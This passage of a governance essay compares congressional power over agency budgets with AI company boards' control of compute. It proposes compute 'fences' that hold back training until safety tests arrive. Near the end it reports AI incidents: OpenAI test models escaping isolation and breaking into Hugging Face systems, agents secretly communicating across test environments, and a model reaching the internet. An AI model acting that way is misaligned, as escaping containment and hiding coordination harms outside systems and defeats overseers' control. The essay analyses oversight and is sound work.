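The House has considered milder versions. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would hold back a quarter of the travel money until the Secretary certifies in writing that the committees have received every execute order the law required and explains how he will meet future deadlines. The clause does not mention the boat videos or the Minab investigation. An amendment from a California representative would have imposed a 25 percent limit tied to civilian harm investigations (Liccardo, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

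The larger fence was still a proposal in early December 2026. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the bill containing it because they opposed the administration's handling of the Iran war, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reported. The vote to take up the bill was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own defense bill eight days later, 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

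In September, the watchdog group POGO (the Project On Government Oversight) expected the two chambers to begin negotiating a final text, and said the Senate might use its committee's bill without a floor vote. In December, the House Armed Services Committee's web page of bill documents, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, still listed no compromise. Since 1976, Congress has enacted the annual defense authorization an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, and this year's is already later than that.

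Congress had also not yet agreed on the separate law that would provide the travel money. The Senate's defense appropriation was still a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026)). On November 23, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee responsible for it said Congress still had to agree on the year's appropriations (Beinart's *Coons* (2026)).

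### The cases and the five conditions

A fence has to be written into law, and the president who signs or vetoes that law also runs the agency. So besides meeting the five conditions for leverage, a fence must be in a bill that can become law. Bush was willing to veto the intelligence bill over interrogation. The fiscal 2026 defense act included a pay raise for troops and many of Trump's own policies, and the travel limit was a minor concession in exchange. The delays to reprogramming in 2023 did not need the president's signature.

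None of the agencies had an obvious outside source of money. They could still draw on money Congress had already provided, which is why the veto mattered so much in 2008. The travel fences also cover only one account, so the limit has less effect if another part of the department can pay for some of a trip, such as the aircraft.

Legislators lose almost nothing if the Secretary does not travel, so his office has reason to believe the threat. In the terms of the earlier model, the chance that the fence holds is high. But the travel budget may be worth much less to officials than avoiding disclosure of an unredacted investigation of a bombed school. Tripling the withheld share adds limited pressure, because the committee cannot withhold more than the whole travel budget.

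Legislators were less willing to make a larger threat, which would have had worse consequences for them. The Senate committee voted 14 to 13 against an amendment that would have barred military spending on operations against Iran unless Congress authorized them. The amendment would also have tied the office's travel money to a report on how the war had affected the military's readiness.

The conditions for ending the penalty varied in clarity. Section 328 was precise, since a briefing for every member would release the money. Lankford's "full faith" standard was vague about what would satisfy it. The seven conditions in section 354 are mostly clear, but the office gets no money for meeting only six. If the Secretary is determined to keep one investigation secret, the fence gives him no financial reason to deliver the videos. Separate fences, each releasing some money for one item, would reward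 partial disclosure.

Committees could check some deliveries more easily than others. The military had disclosed 64 boat strikes by June 16, 2026, so the armed services committees know roughly how many videos to expect, though they may struggle to tell whether someone has edited one. The Gang of Eight could compare the number of documents it received with the number that investigators had recovered. After the Syria briefings, members could confirm that everyone had attended but not that the briefers had told them everything.

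### Why these cases may mislead

These disputes are unusual because legislators complained about them publicly. When an agency answers after a private phone call about its budget, there may be no public record, so the most effective threats might leave the least evidence. Failures can be just as hard to see, for example when a committee drops a request because its members don't want to fight over money. Three selected cases can't establish a success rate, and they could make withholding money look either more or less effective than it is.

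They also lack a comparison. Measuring the effect of money would require similar requests to similar agencies, some with funding attached and some without. Nobody knows whether the Justice Department would have shared the documents in April 2023 if the committee had approved every reprogramming request on time.

The three cases offer limited evidence about the intelligence committees, because none shows what happens when an enacted fence withholds an intelligence agency's money. The only fence from those committees was in a bill that the president vetoed, and in 2023 they used delays and threats. The fence that became law came from the armed services committees.

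Routine fences might be more informative. The Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill has at least four sections whose titles tie money to a report or briefing. One would hold back 15 percent of the Air Force Secretary's travel money until the armed services committees receive an unclassified briefing on a delayed construction project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. The Air Force probably has little to hide about the project, so the committees may well get the briefing on time, and few people outside them would notice.

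## Why the intelligence committees' control of money is often weak

Even without a veto, a fence in an intelligence authorization bill can be defeated if the appropriations committees want the agency to have the money. Members of the intelligence committees have complained for decades that officials take advantage of this.

### Threats that others have to carry out

The political scientist Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), attributed much of the weakness to Congress's own limited expertise and divided control of the budget. She drew on interviews with more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff. Most explanations at the time focused instead on the secrecy of President George W. Bush's administration.

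Zegart's argument begins with the division between the intelligence committees, which authorize money, and the appropriators, who provide it. An intelligence committee can threaten to cut a program, but the appropriators have to make the cut, and an agency can quietly ask them to fund the program anyway. At a Senate hearing in November 2007, Zegart said an intelligence official called this the "two-parent approach: If mom says no, go to dad." In the transcript, published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence Activities* (2009), Tim Roemer, a former member of the House intelligence committee, said the committee often authorized money for a reserve corps of Arabic, Urdu and other foreign-language speakers, but the money never made it into the appropriation.

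The appropriators' decisions stand in any year when Congress passes no intelligence authorization act, and it passed none between 2004 and 2010. Section 504 requires agencies to have an authorization as well as an appropriation. To keep the agencies running, however, the annual defense appropriations acts declare that the intelligence money they provide counts as authorized until an intelligence authorization act passes.

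Secrecy makes it easier for agencies to go around the intelligence committees. If appropriators restore money that the armed services committees wanted to cut from a fighter plane, the change is usually public, and any senator can object to it on the floor. Intelligence budgets are classified, and few of individual legislators' staff have the clearances to read them. One congressional staffer told Zegart that an intelligence authorizer who disliked the appropriators' decision could do little except hold up the entire defense appropriations bill, and that nobody would do that.

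The appropriators also have little time to spend on intelligence. In fiscal 2010, the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of $636.3 billion, or about $91 billion per staff member. The median for the Senate's appropriations subcommittees was about $25 billion per staff member. Senator Kit Bond, who served on both the defense subcommittee and the intelligence committee, said in 2007 that fewer than half a dozen of the subcommittee's staff wrote the intelligence portion of its bill. The intelligence committee had almost 50 people working only on intelligence. According to Bond, the subcommittee approved the whole defense bill in about 20 minutes.

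Dollars per staffer is a rough measure, since a large payroll may need less scrutiny than a small satellite program. The comparison with the median also overstates how much defense stands out. The subcommittee for labor, health and education oversees about $82 billion per staffer, according to Zegart's figures. But the budget it oversees is public, so outside groups can catch what its staff miss.

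Zegart concludes that the intelligence committees cannot credibly threaten an agency's budget, so officials have less reason to respond to their demands. Lee Hamilton said that when he chaired the House committee, agencies "frequently, continually bypassed" it and paid him no particular attention. He had to lobby the senior appropriators himself. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who served on both the intelligence and appropriations committees, said at a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing that Congress controls funding only in theory: "When push comes to shove, that budget's going to get passed."

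The argument applies better to a threatened cut than to a fence that has become law. The limit on the Defense Secretary's travel money was in an authorization act, and it bound his office regardless of what the appropriators thought. But the intelligence committees have not matched the armed services committees' record of passing a bill every year for decades.

Limited expertise also weakens the committees' control of money, because a committee has to understand a program before it can tell which part's funding to threaten or what to ask for. Only 2 of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 had ever worked for an intelligence agency. House rules limited most members of the intelligence committee to eight years, and former Senate chairman Bob Graham estimated that learning the basics took half of that. Between 1975 and 2008, only 5 percent of the House intelligence committee's members served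 ten years or more, compared with 32 percent on the House Armed Services Committee.

### The satellite program

In December 2004, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate intelligence committee's vice chairman, took the unusual step of criticizing a classified program on the Senate floor. He called it unjustified, wasteful and dangerous to national security. The committee had voted twice to end it, with support from both parties, but the appropriators had overruled those votes. Rockefeller did not describe the program, but the *New York Times* reported that it was a spy satellite system whose cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The satellites could reportedly take photographs only in daylight and clear weather.

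Bond told a similar story in 2007 about a program the executive branch had proposed in 2000. He said successive leaders of the Senate committee had opposed it, as had every outside technical review, the advisory board of the agency running it, and the first Director of National Intelligence. The program had ended only recently, after losses "in the billions of dollars." Aftergood (2007), in *Intelligence Oversight Deflected by Appropriators*, inferred that Bond meant a satellite program called MISTY. Zegart thought it unclear whether Bond and Rockefeller were describing the same program.

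The public has heard mostly one side of this dispute. The appropriators may have had reasons for continued funding that they could not discuss, and outsiders cannot read the reviews Bond cited. The committee sometimes prevailed. A staffer told Zegart in 2009 that the Senate had objected to three satellite programs over five years and that two had ended, though they had kept their funding "longer than they should have."

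The dispute was about whether to buy satellites, and the committee seems to have known a good deal about the program it opposed, so the dispute is indirect evidence about disclosure. Still, officials who have seen the committee fail twice to stop a program have little reason to fear that it will withhold money over a missing document.

### Attempts to combine the two powers

One solution would be to let the intelligence committees appropriate money as well as authorize it. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission recommended giving both powers to either a single joint committee or one committee in each chamber. On October 7, 2004, the Senate voted 74 to 23 against an amendment by Senator John McCain that would have given its intelligence committee the Appropriations Committee's power over intelligence spending. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 200* shows that majorities of both parties opposed the amendment.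 Only one member of the Appropriations Committee voted for it, and he also served on the intelligence committee.

The Senate then adopted a weaker set of reforms, with only six senators opposed. McCain was one of them, according to the Congressional Record. The resolution ended term limits on the Senate intelligence committee and called for a new appropriations subcommittee just for intelligence. The defense subcommittee, which would have lost control of that money, opposed the new subcommittee, and the Senate has never created it.

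In February 2007, Rockefeller instead signed an agreement with the leading appropriators to share staff access and let each committee comment on the other's plans. He told the hearing that it had "made great strides." Bond went through its four promises and said each had failed. For example, staff were supposed to receive invitations to the other committee's intelligence hearings, but when Bond asked, he found only one person who had been invited, and only once. The intelligence committee saw the appropriators' proposals just before the vote, too late to influence them.

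Rockefeller found the idea of combining the powers "deeply attractive," but worried that losing another vote by a wide margin would weaken his position in everyday dealings with the appropriators. Senators introduced further proposals in 2007, 2008 and 2009, but none passed.

Zegart attributes these failures to legislators protecting their own committees' power. But the Congressional Research Service reports concerns that the merger itself would separate intelligence programs from the military operations they support and remove a check within Congress by concentrating power in two small committees.

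James Saturno, a specialist at the research service, told the 2007 hearing that the House had tried something similar from 1880, when it began giving several policy committees the power to fund the programs they supervised. Those committees thought the appropriators were too stingy. By the early twentieth century, critics complained that agencies shopped around for the most generous committee and that spending had risen as a result. Congress reunited the appropriations power in the 1920s. Giving intelligence committees the power to appropriate money could also raise spending, since members who know a program well may become its advocates.

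Rockefeller also thought the focus on appropriators "misses the larger point," because the administration was the greater obstacle. The week before the hearing, officials who knew about the CIA's detention and interrogation program had arrived to answer questions from the committee's staff, but someone told them "to go to the airport and leave." The committee could at least negotiate with the appropriators, he said, but not with an administration that refused to talk.

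### Money from elsewhere

Even when the committees and appropriators agree, an agency or the White House may find other money. The best-known example is the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. Congress passed a series of restrictions on American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The restrictions were named after Edward Boland, the House intelligence committee's first chairman. The strictest version, passed in October 1984, barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency involved in intelligence from spending money to support the contras' military operations.

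Staff at the National Security Council, which advises the president, kept the contras supplied with money that Congress had not provided. Saudi Arabia gave about $32 million, and private donors gave more. The staff also helped divert several million dollars to the contras from the profits of secret weapons sales to Iran. In 1985 Hamilton, by then chairman of the House committee, asked about reports that the staff were helping the contras, and the president's national security adviser assured him that they were obeying the law. The adviser later pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress.

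Outside money can get around a fence just as it got around the Boland amendments, which were riders. It also leaves fewer budget records for the committees to examine. The amendments did have some force, since officials would not have needed Saudi money if they could have kept using the CIA's. After the Iran-Contra affair became public in late 1986, it led to criminal convictions and closer supervision. In 1989 Congress gave the CIA an independent inspector general who reports to the intelligence committees.

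### Unspent reserves

An agency with enough savings can keep operating without complying when Congress withholds funds until it meets a condition. In the mid-1990s, the Senate intelligence committee discovered that the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency, had far more money than it had reported.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* (1995), the committee asked about a $300 million complex under construction in Virginia, which local officials had thought was for the aerospace company Rockwell. The complex was the satellite agency's new headquarters, with 30 percent more office space than the agency needed. The agency was paying for it out of operating money and had never asked for a specific construction appropriation. Investigators then found more than $1 billion in unspent funds that the agency had not reported to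 Congress or to its supervisors at the CIA and the Pentagon.

The money had accumulated because Congress paid for satellites years in advance, while contractors spent it more slowly than planned. By May 1996, the estimate had risen to about $4 billion. In a House debate that month, printed in the Congressional Record, Representative Barney Frank argued that the agency had "gamed the system." Representative Norm Dicks blamed "lousy bookkeeping" and said there was no evidence that anyone had misspent the money. A CIA inquiry had found nothing illegal.

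Whatever the motive for the reserve, it would have let the agency keep operating for a time if Congress had withheld a few hundred million dollars pending a report. Managers could have drawn on money from earlier years, and the committees would not have known why withholding funds wasn't working. Nobody has shown that the agency used its reserve this way.

Congress had more leverage once it knew about the money. The appropriators cut the agency's budget by more than $1 billion, according to Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Congress Erodes Intelligence Budget Secrecy* (1995). Congress also limited the agency's carryover to one month's worth of funds. The agency's two top officials lost their jobs in February 1996, according to Lewthwaite's *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office*. Frank still thought the penalty was too mild. Some of the recovered money went to operations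 in Bosnia and other defense needs, so the executive branch still got to use it.

### Legal exemptions

Congress can also waive its own restrictions. On January 22, 2018, it passed a stopgap funding law to end a government shutdown. Section 148 of that law let officials spend money from a missile defense appropriation, passed the month before, "notwithstanding" the authorization requirement in section 504.

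Senators Richard Burr and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, tried to change the wording on the Senate floor. Burr, usually a strong defender of the intelligence agencies, warned that they could now spend money as they saw fit. "If you neuter the committee, you neuter our oversight," he said, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Warner said an administration could begin covert activities without giving the committee a chance to object. Senator Thad Cochran, chairman of the Appropriations Committee, blocked the change and said the administration had requested the wording.

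The Intercept's *Top Republican Warns That Under New Spending Bill...* quotes a spokesperson for the House appropriators calling the provision "standard language." An unnamed congressional staffer said it mainly concerned missile defense and was no "blank check." The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2018), supports the staffer's account more than Burr's, because it exempts only money from that one appropriation. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that money was for intelligence. The stopgap law lasted less than three weeks, so the immediate effect was probably small.

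The episode matters more as an example of how easily an exemption can pass. Few legislators would have restarted the government shutdown over one sentence about section 504, and the intelligence committees could not remove the sentence without the appropriators' help.

### Officials who would rather lose the money

Sometimes an administration cares more about withholding information from Congress than about the money. A 1960 case involved foreign aid rather than intelligence. Congress had made funding for the aid program's inspection office depend on giving legislators the documents they requested. President Dwight Eisenhower refused to release some that a House subcommittee wanted. In December, the Comptroller General, who leads Congress's audit agency, ruled that the office could no longer spend its money, but Eisenhower's attorney general said it could.

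Enforcing the fence would have done little harm to the people refusing the request. It would have withheld money from the inspectors whose job was to find waste in the aid program, which could have left Congress with even less information.

An administration may also ignore the restriction. At the 2007 hearing, Senator Russ Feingold said the Bush administration had stated in writing that it would disregard Congress's budgetary oversight of a classified program. He asked Hamilton and Roemer what Congress should do if officials withheld information and also ignored its control of the money. They said Congress should withhold the money, which does little good if officials are willing to spend it anyway. Doing so would violate the Antideficiency Act, but the Justice Department, which is part of the same administration, decides whether to prosecute.

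### Influence that leaves no record

The argument that oversight is weak relies partly on the little that outsiders can count. Zegart found that the House intelligence committee held only 23 hearings in 2005, compared with 104 for the committee on foreign affairs. Such counts can understate or overstate oversight. The Senate committee held more than 60 oversight hearings and meetings in 2007, but Feinstein complained that two afternoons a week went to briefings on current crises, which she did not consider oversight.

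Much of the committees' work happens in phone calls, emails and staff meetings about the budget. These can produce information without any threat. For example, senators asked an ordinary question about the construction of the satellite agency's headquarters and ended up finding a reserve larger than many agencies' annual budgets.

Officials may also hold back because they expect trouble from Congress. Zegart notes that some intelligence officials call this "the threat of the green felt table," meaning the prospect of having to explain themselves at a hearing. If a manager drops a doubtful program to avoid a budget cut, the committee has influenced the agency without holding a hearing or changing a law. Such influence is plausible but very hard to test, because an agency that fears its overseers can look the same from outside as one that ignores them.

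The authorization requirement seems to matter to the people who work with it. Hours before the 2007 hearing, intelligence officials called Bond's staff because they worried about programs that had an appropriation but no authorization. They would have had little reason to call if an appropriation were all they needed. Burr and Warner, who knew the classified details, also thought the requirement important enough to fight publicly over a brief exemption.

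### Changes since 2011

The division that Zegart described is still in place. In 2007, the House tried a compromise, a panel of appropriators and intelligence committee members that reviewed the intelligence budget. Roemer said the panel brought more staff and attention to the subject, and that the defense subcommittee generally accepted its recommendations. The House abolished the panel in 2011 and let three appropriators attend the intelligence committee's hearings and briefings instead. As of late 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate had still not set up its intelligence appropriations subcommittee, and the House intelligence committee still had term limits.

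The committees have gained more help gathering information. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2010 created an inspector general for all the intelligence agencies and strengthened the inspectors general at four defense intelligence agencies. It also reaffirmed that Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, could review intelligence agencies. In 2011 the Director of National Intelligence told agencies to cooperate with its auditors, but exempted "intelligence capabilities and activities," which include much of what the committees would want to know about.

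A newer problem is that the executive branch may not want all the money that Congress provides. In August 2025, the Trump administration moved to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to act. The Supreme Court let it keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. The publicly known disputes of this kind mostly concerned domestic programs and foreign aid, and no public evidence shows that the administration treated intelligence money the same way.

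Such refusals could still weaken an intelligence fence, because an agency might not get the money even after meeting the condition. Threatening a cut also gives a committee little leverage over leaders who want a smaller agency. In August 2025, the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to shrink her own office by more than 40 percent. A committee that wanted information from that office would have to threaten something the office's leaders did want to keep.

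## What a company board can do with its control of the budget

Among those who oversee safety at an AI company, perhaps only the board of directors holds anything like Congress's power over an intelligence agency's money. Outside testers and the company's own safety staff can ask for test results, but they don't approve the budget of the people who hold those results. The board does. In some ways it has more control over its company than Congress has over the CIA, because it can act by majority vote at a single meeting, without a second chamber or a president's signature.

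### The powers of a Delaware board

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law puts a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board. That general power covers the annual budget, though the section doesn't mention one, so directors can send a budget back or attach conditions to part of it. They can also dismiss the chief executive, whereas no congressional committee can fire the head of the CIA.

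Under section 220, a director may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, where the company must prove the purpose is improper. Courts read this right broadly, but they have let companies withhold some legal advice from directors in an open dispute with the company.

On paper, a board can order an executive to hand over a test result and dismiss one who refuses, so it does not need to withhold funds until it gets the result. But directors may not know which tests took place. The law also lets them rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, so a director who accepts a reassuring summary is usually safe from a lawsuit.

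Executives also lose very little by leaving a board's question unanswered, because training continues on schedule while the board waits. If the board has fenced the funds, the work stops if they don't answer, and no director has to accuse anyone of hiding something.

Delaware's courts give directors some reason to ask questions. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. But the law requires only that directors make a good-faith effort to set up such a procedure and pay attention to it, and shareholders rarely win these cases.

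A board can also delegate its powers to a committee of its own members, so it could give a safety committee control over some of the company's compute by ordinary resolution. This would be harder for OpenAI than for most companies, because its safety committee belongs to a different corporation.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later set up a business to raise money. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors can favor public goals even if that lowers profits somewhat (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors.

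The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's recapitalization in return for commitments. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) lists these commitments, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes nearly the same ones.

Several commitments concern the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. The committee reviews how the company handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. A contract is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions in this area. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

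The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety and security. This right doesn't entitle him to information, such as a test result, that executives don't send to the directors. Nor can he simply rely on section 220 to inspect the company's records, because he is a director of the nonprofit, not the company.

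The California memorandum does not give the committee authority over the company's budget or compute. One paragraph lists six company actions that need the nonprofit's written approval, including changing the mission and selling major assets, but the list does not include approving a budget or starting a training run.

Another paragraph requires the company to give the nonprofit that oversees it the staff, models and other support the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This guarantees the nonprofit resources but does not let the committee withhold anything from the company.

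The committee's approval right might cover training runs as well as model releases. Starting a training run without reliable containment is arguably an action relating to safety, so the committee might be able to refuse approval until it sees certain test results. That depends on the contract and on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, neither of which OpenAI has published.

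### What the committee has done so far

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and policy advocates that had campaigned against the restructuring, assessed in September whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments. The best evidence that the committee uses its powers came from Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model's release. At other times it had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed releases. He said the company had not pushed back.

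The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on providing resources. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. The committee consists entirely of part-time board members. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization."

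The two boards also had the same members, apart from Kolter. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and by September it had not named one. The two directors it added that summer joined both boards.

This overlap could help the committee influence spending, because its members other than Kolter also sit on the company's board, where they can vote on the budget and inspect the records. But they would have to persuade colleagues who are responsible for the company's commercial success, a responsibility they share. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warned that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep the two roles apart.

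The coalition is critical of OpenAI, and it based several of its findings on a lack of public information. OpenAI may, for example, have lent staff to the committee without announcing it. Kolter's testimony is firmer evidence because he gave it under oath, but he did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the committee wanted to know.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

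Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no parent nonprofit. Its stockholders elect some directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects others. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company. When the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board, the trust's appointees became a majority.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which began the process, created five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

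One special share in Anthropic carries 50.1 percent of the vote. It belongs to a company whose members are chief executive Dario Amodei and the six other co-founders, so nobody can outvote them (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Their majority applies to general shareholder matters, while the trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

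Shareholders do not normally vote on a company's annual budget, so the founders' 50.1 percent does not decide it directly. The board legally controls the budget, and the trust chooses most of its members. The trust's appointees could attach a safety condition to the budget without a contract between two corporations, which makes this arrangement simpler than OpenAI's in one respect.

But the trust only chooses the directors, who then make up their own minds about the budget. The founders may also be able to change the arrangement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body," and expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely.

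If he is right, directors who withheld compute from Anthropic's managers would be confronting people who have considerable power over how the company chooses its directors. The head of the CIA, by contrast, has no vote on who sits on the intelligence committees. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' control lapses once the number of them in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

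### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board tried to use its greatest power over management, the power to dismiss the chief executive. Four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The nonprofit controlled the whole business at the time.

The dispute was partly about what the board had been told. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said in a podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that they could therefore hardly tell how well those processes worked. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety. It concluded that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him.

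Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them, and Reuters reported that other investors were considering a lawsuit. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to make their decision, and no court overruled them. They failed because carrying it out would have destroyed the organization they were responsible for. Much of an AI company's value lies in employees who can resign together, and many of OpenAI's were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors also never gave staff a detailed explanation, which made it hard to support them.

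The employee revolt over Altman's removal is strong evidence against threatening to dismiss a popular chief executive, but much weaker evidence against smaller penalties. Employees who would resign over his removal would probably not resign because a training run finished ten days late, especially if the board had announced the condition months before. The committee's two formal delays seem to have caused no revolt.

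The episode may still have weakened the board's position. Directors and executives now know how it ended, so a demand for documents backed by the threat of dismissal is less believable than it was in 2022.

Not For Private Gain explains that shareholders can now also remove members of the company's board by a two-thirds vote, up to one-third of them in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26 percent of the shares after the restructuring. If it opposed a removal and every share carried one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90 percent of the remaining votes, so they would be fairly unlikely to succeed unless the nonprofit's stake shrank.

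### Halting a release

OpenAI's committee may not need control of the budget if its power to halt a release has the same effect, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it sometimes does. The company cannot earn money from a new model until the committee finishes its review, so a slow answer to a request for more data delays that revenue. If a test result already exists and contains no surprises, the company is clearly better off sending it than waiting.

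A short delay is a proportionate response to a missing document, but the threat behind it is that the committee will refuse to release the model at all. Refusal could waste months of work across the company and drive away customers, so executives may doubt that the committee would go that far over one incomplete answer. In the framework described earlier, what the committee can withhold is very valuable, but the committee becomes less likely to hold firm as the delay grows.

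The power also takes effect late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages. During research, the company trains and tests the model in an isolated environment. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI called this a major change in risk. Customers get the model only in external deployment.

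A power that covers only releases does not reach the first two stages, where serious incidents can happen. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so blocking its release would not have prevented the incident.

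The company had earlier warnings that a safety committee would have wanted to see. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, a team noticed in May that agents from separate test environments were communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand what it meant. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it "was not required." The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the committee.

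OpenAI's rules cover some internal use. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower policy to comply with California and European Union law. *Not For Private Gain* notes that this policy mostly covers models deployed outside the company. Breaking it can bring penalties in California, so the rules on internal use have less legal force than the rules on release.

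The November account adds an earlier checkpoint. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, including from research to use by employees. This resembles a fence, because the people who want to use the model must first produce evidence.

But managers seem to control most of the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject them, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. In the November account, the same group may check decisions at each stage, and the committee again oversees them. Such a review can give management better information without giving the committee any more.

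### A fence on a training run

A board could attach a condition to a training budget that takes effect before the model is finished. Suppose a company plans to train a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days. The board approves the run but releases the last 10 percent of the compute only after its safety committee receives the results of three named tests. The tests measure how well the model can carry out cyberattacks, how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it tries to escape from isolation. Staff must test a copy of the model saved on day 75 and send the committee the full logs, not just a summary.

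In this invented example, a chip costs $2 an hour to use, so the whole run costs $480 million and the fenced part costs $48 million. Without the results, training stops at the end of day 90. Each day of delay after that leaves $4.8 million worth of computing idle, unless the company finds another use for the chips.

OpenAI has already endorsed a similar idea. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI described its guidelines as initial and full safety cases as "an aspirational north star." A board fence, which would withhold money until the documentation was delivered, would add a deadline, a recipient outside management and an automatic consequence.

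The fence works only if managers cannot get the compute elsewhere. Executives generally can't raise large sums without the board, but they could more easily borrow chips from another project, much as an agency reprograms funds. They could also ask for more than they need. If a run needs 100 units of compute and the budget is 112, the 90 percent that managers can use is enough to finish the run, and the fence withholds only the excess. Managers could also call the last phase of training a separate run.

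To prevent this, the condition would have to cover all training of the same model, and the committee would need the company's compute records. The board would have to control who may use the chips, because refusing to pay for computing would not help much. Anthropic has roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, by Mowshowitz's count, so it may owe the money whether or not a particular run goes ahead.

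OpenAI has built a central system that can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program the researchers wrote, according to 日本時事新聞. It seems technically possible to enforce a limit on a training run with a similar system, although the company's employees would presumably operate it.

A company can also lose part of its training time without stopping everything else. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. The company also began requiring closer monitoring, which adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for its most capable training runs. After one of its most capable models reached the internet through a flaw in its isolation, OpenAI stopped training and testing those models from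 September 20 to October 1. Nothing public suggests that the board's committee ordered any of this, but managers accepted longer interruptions than the ten days of training at stake in the example.

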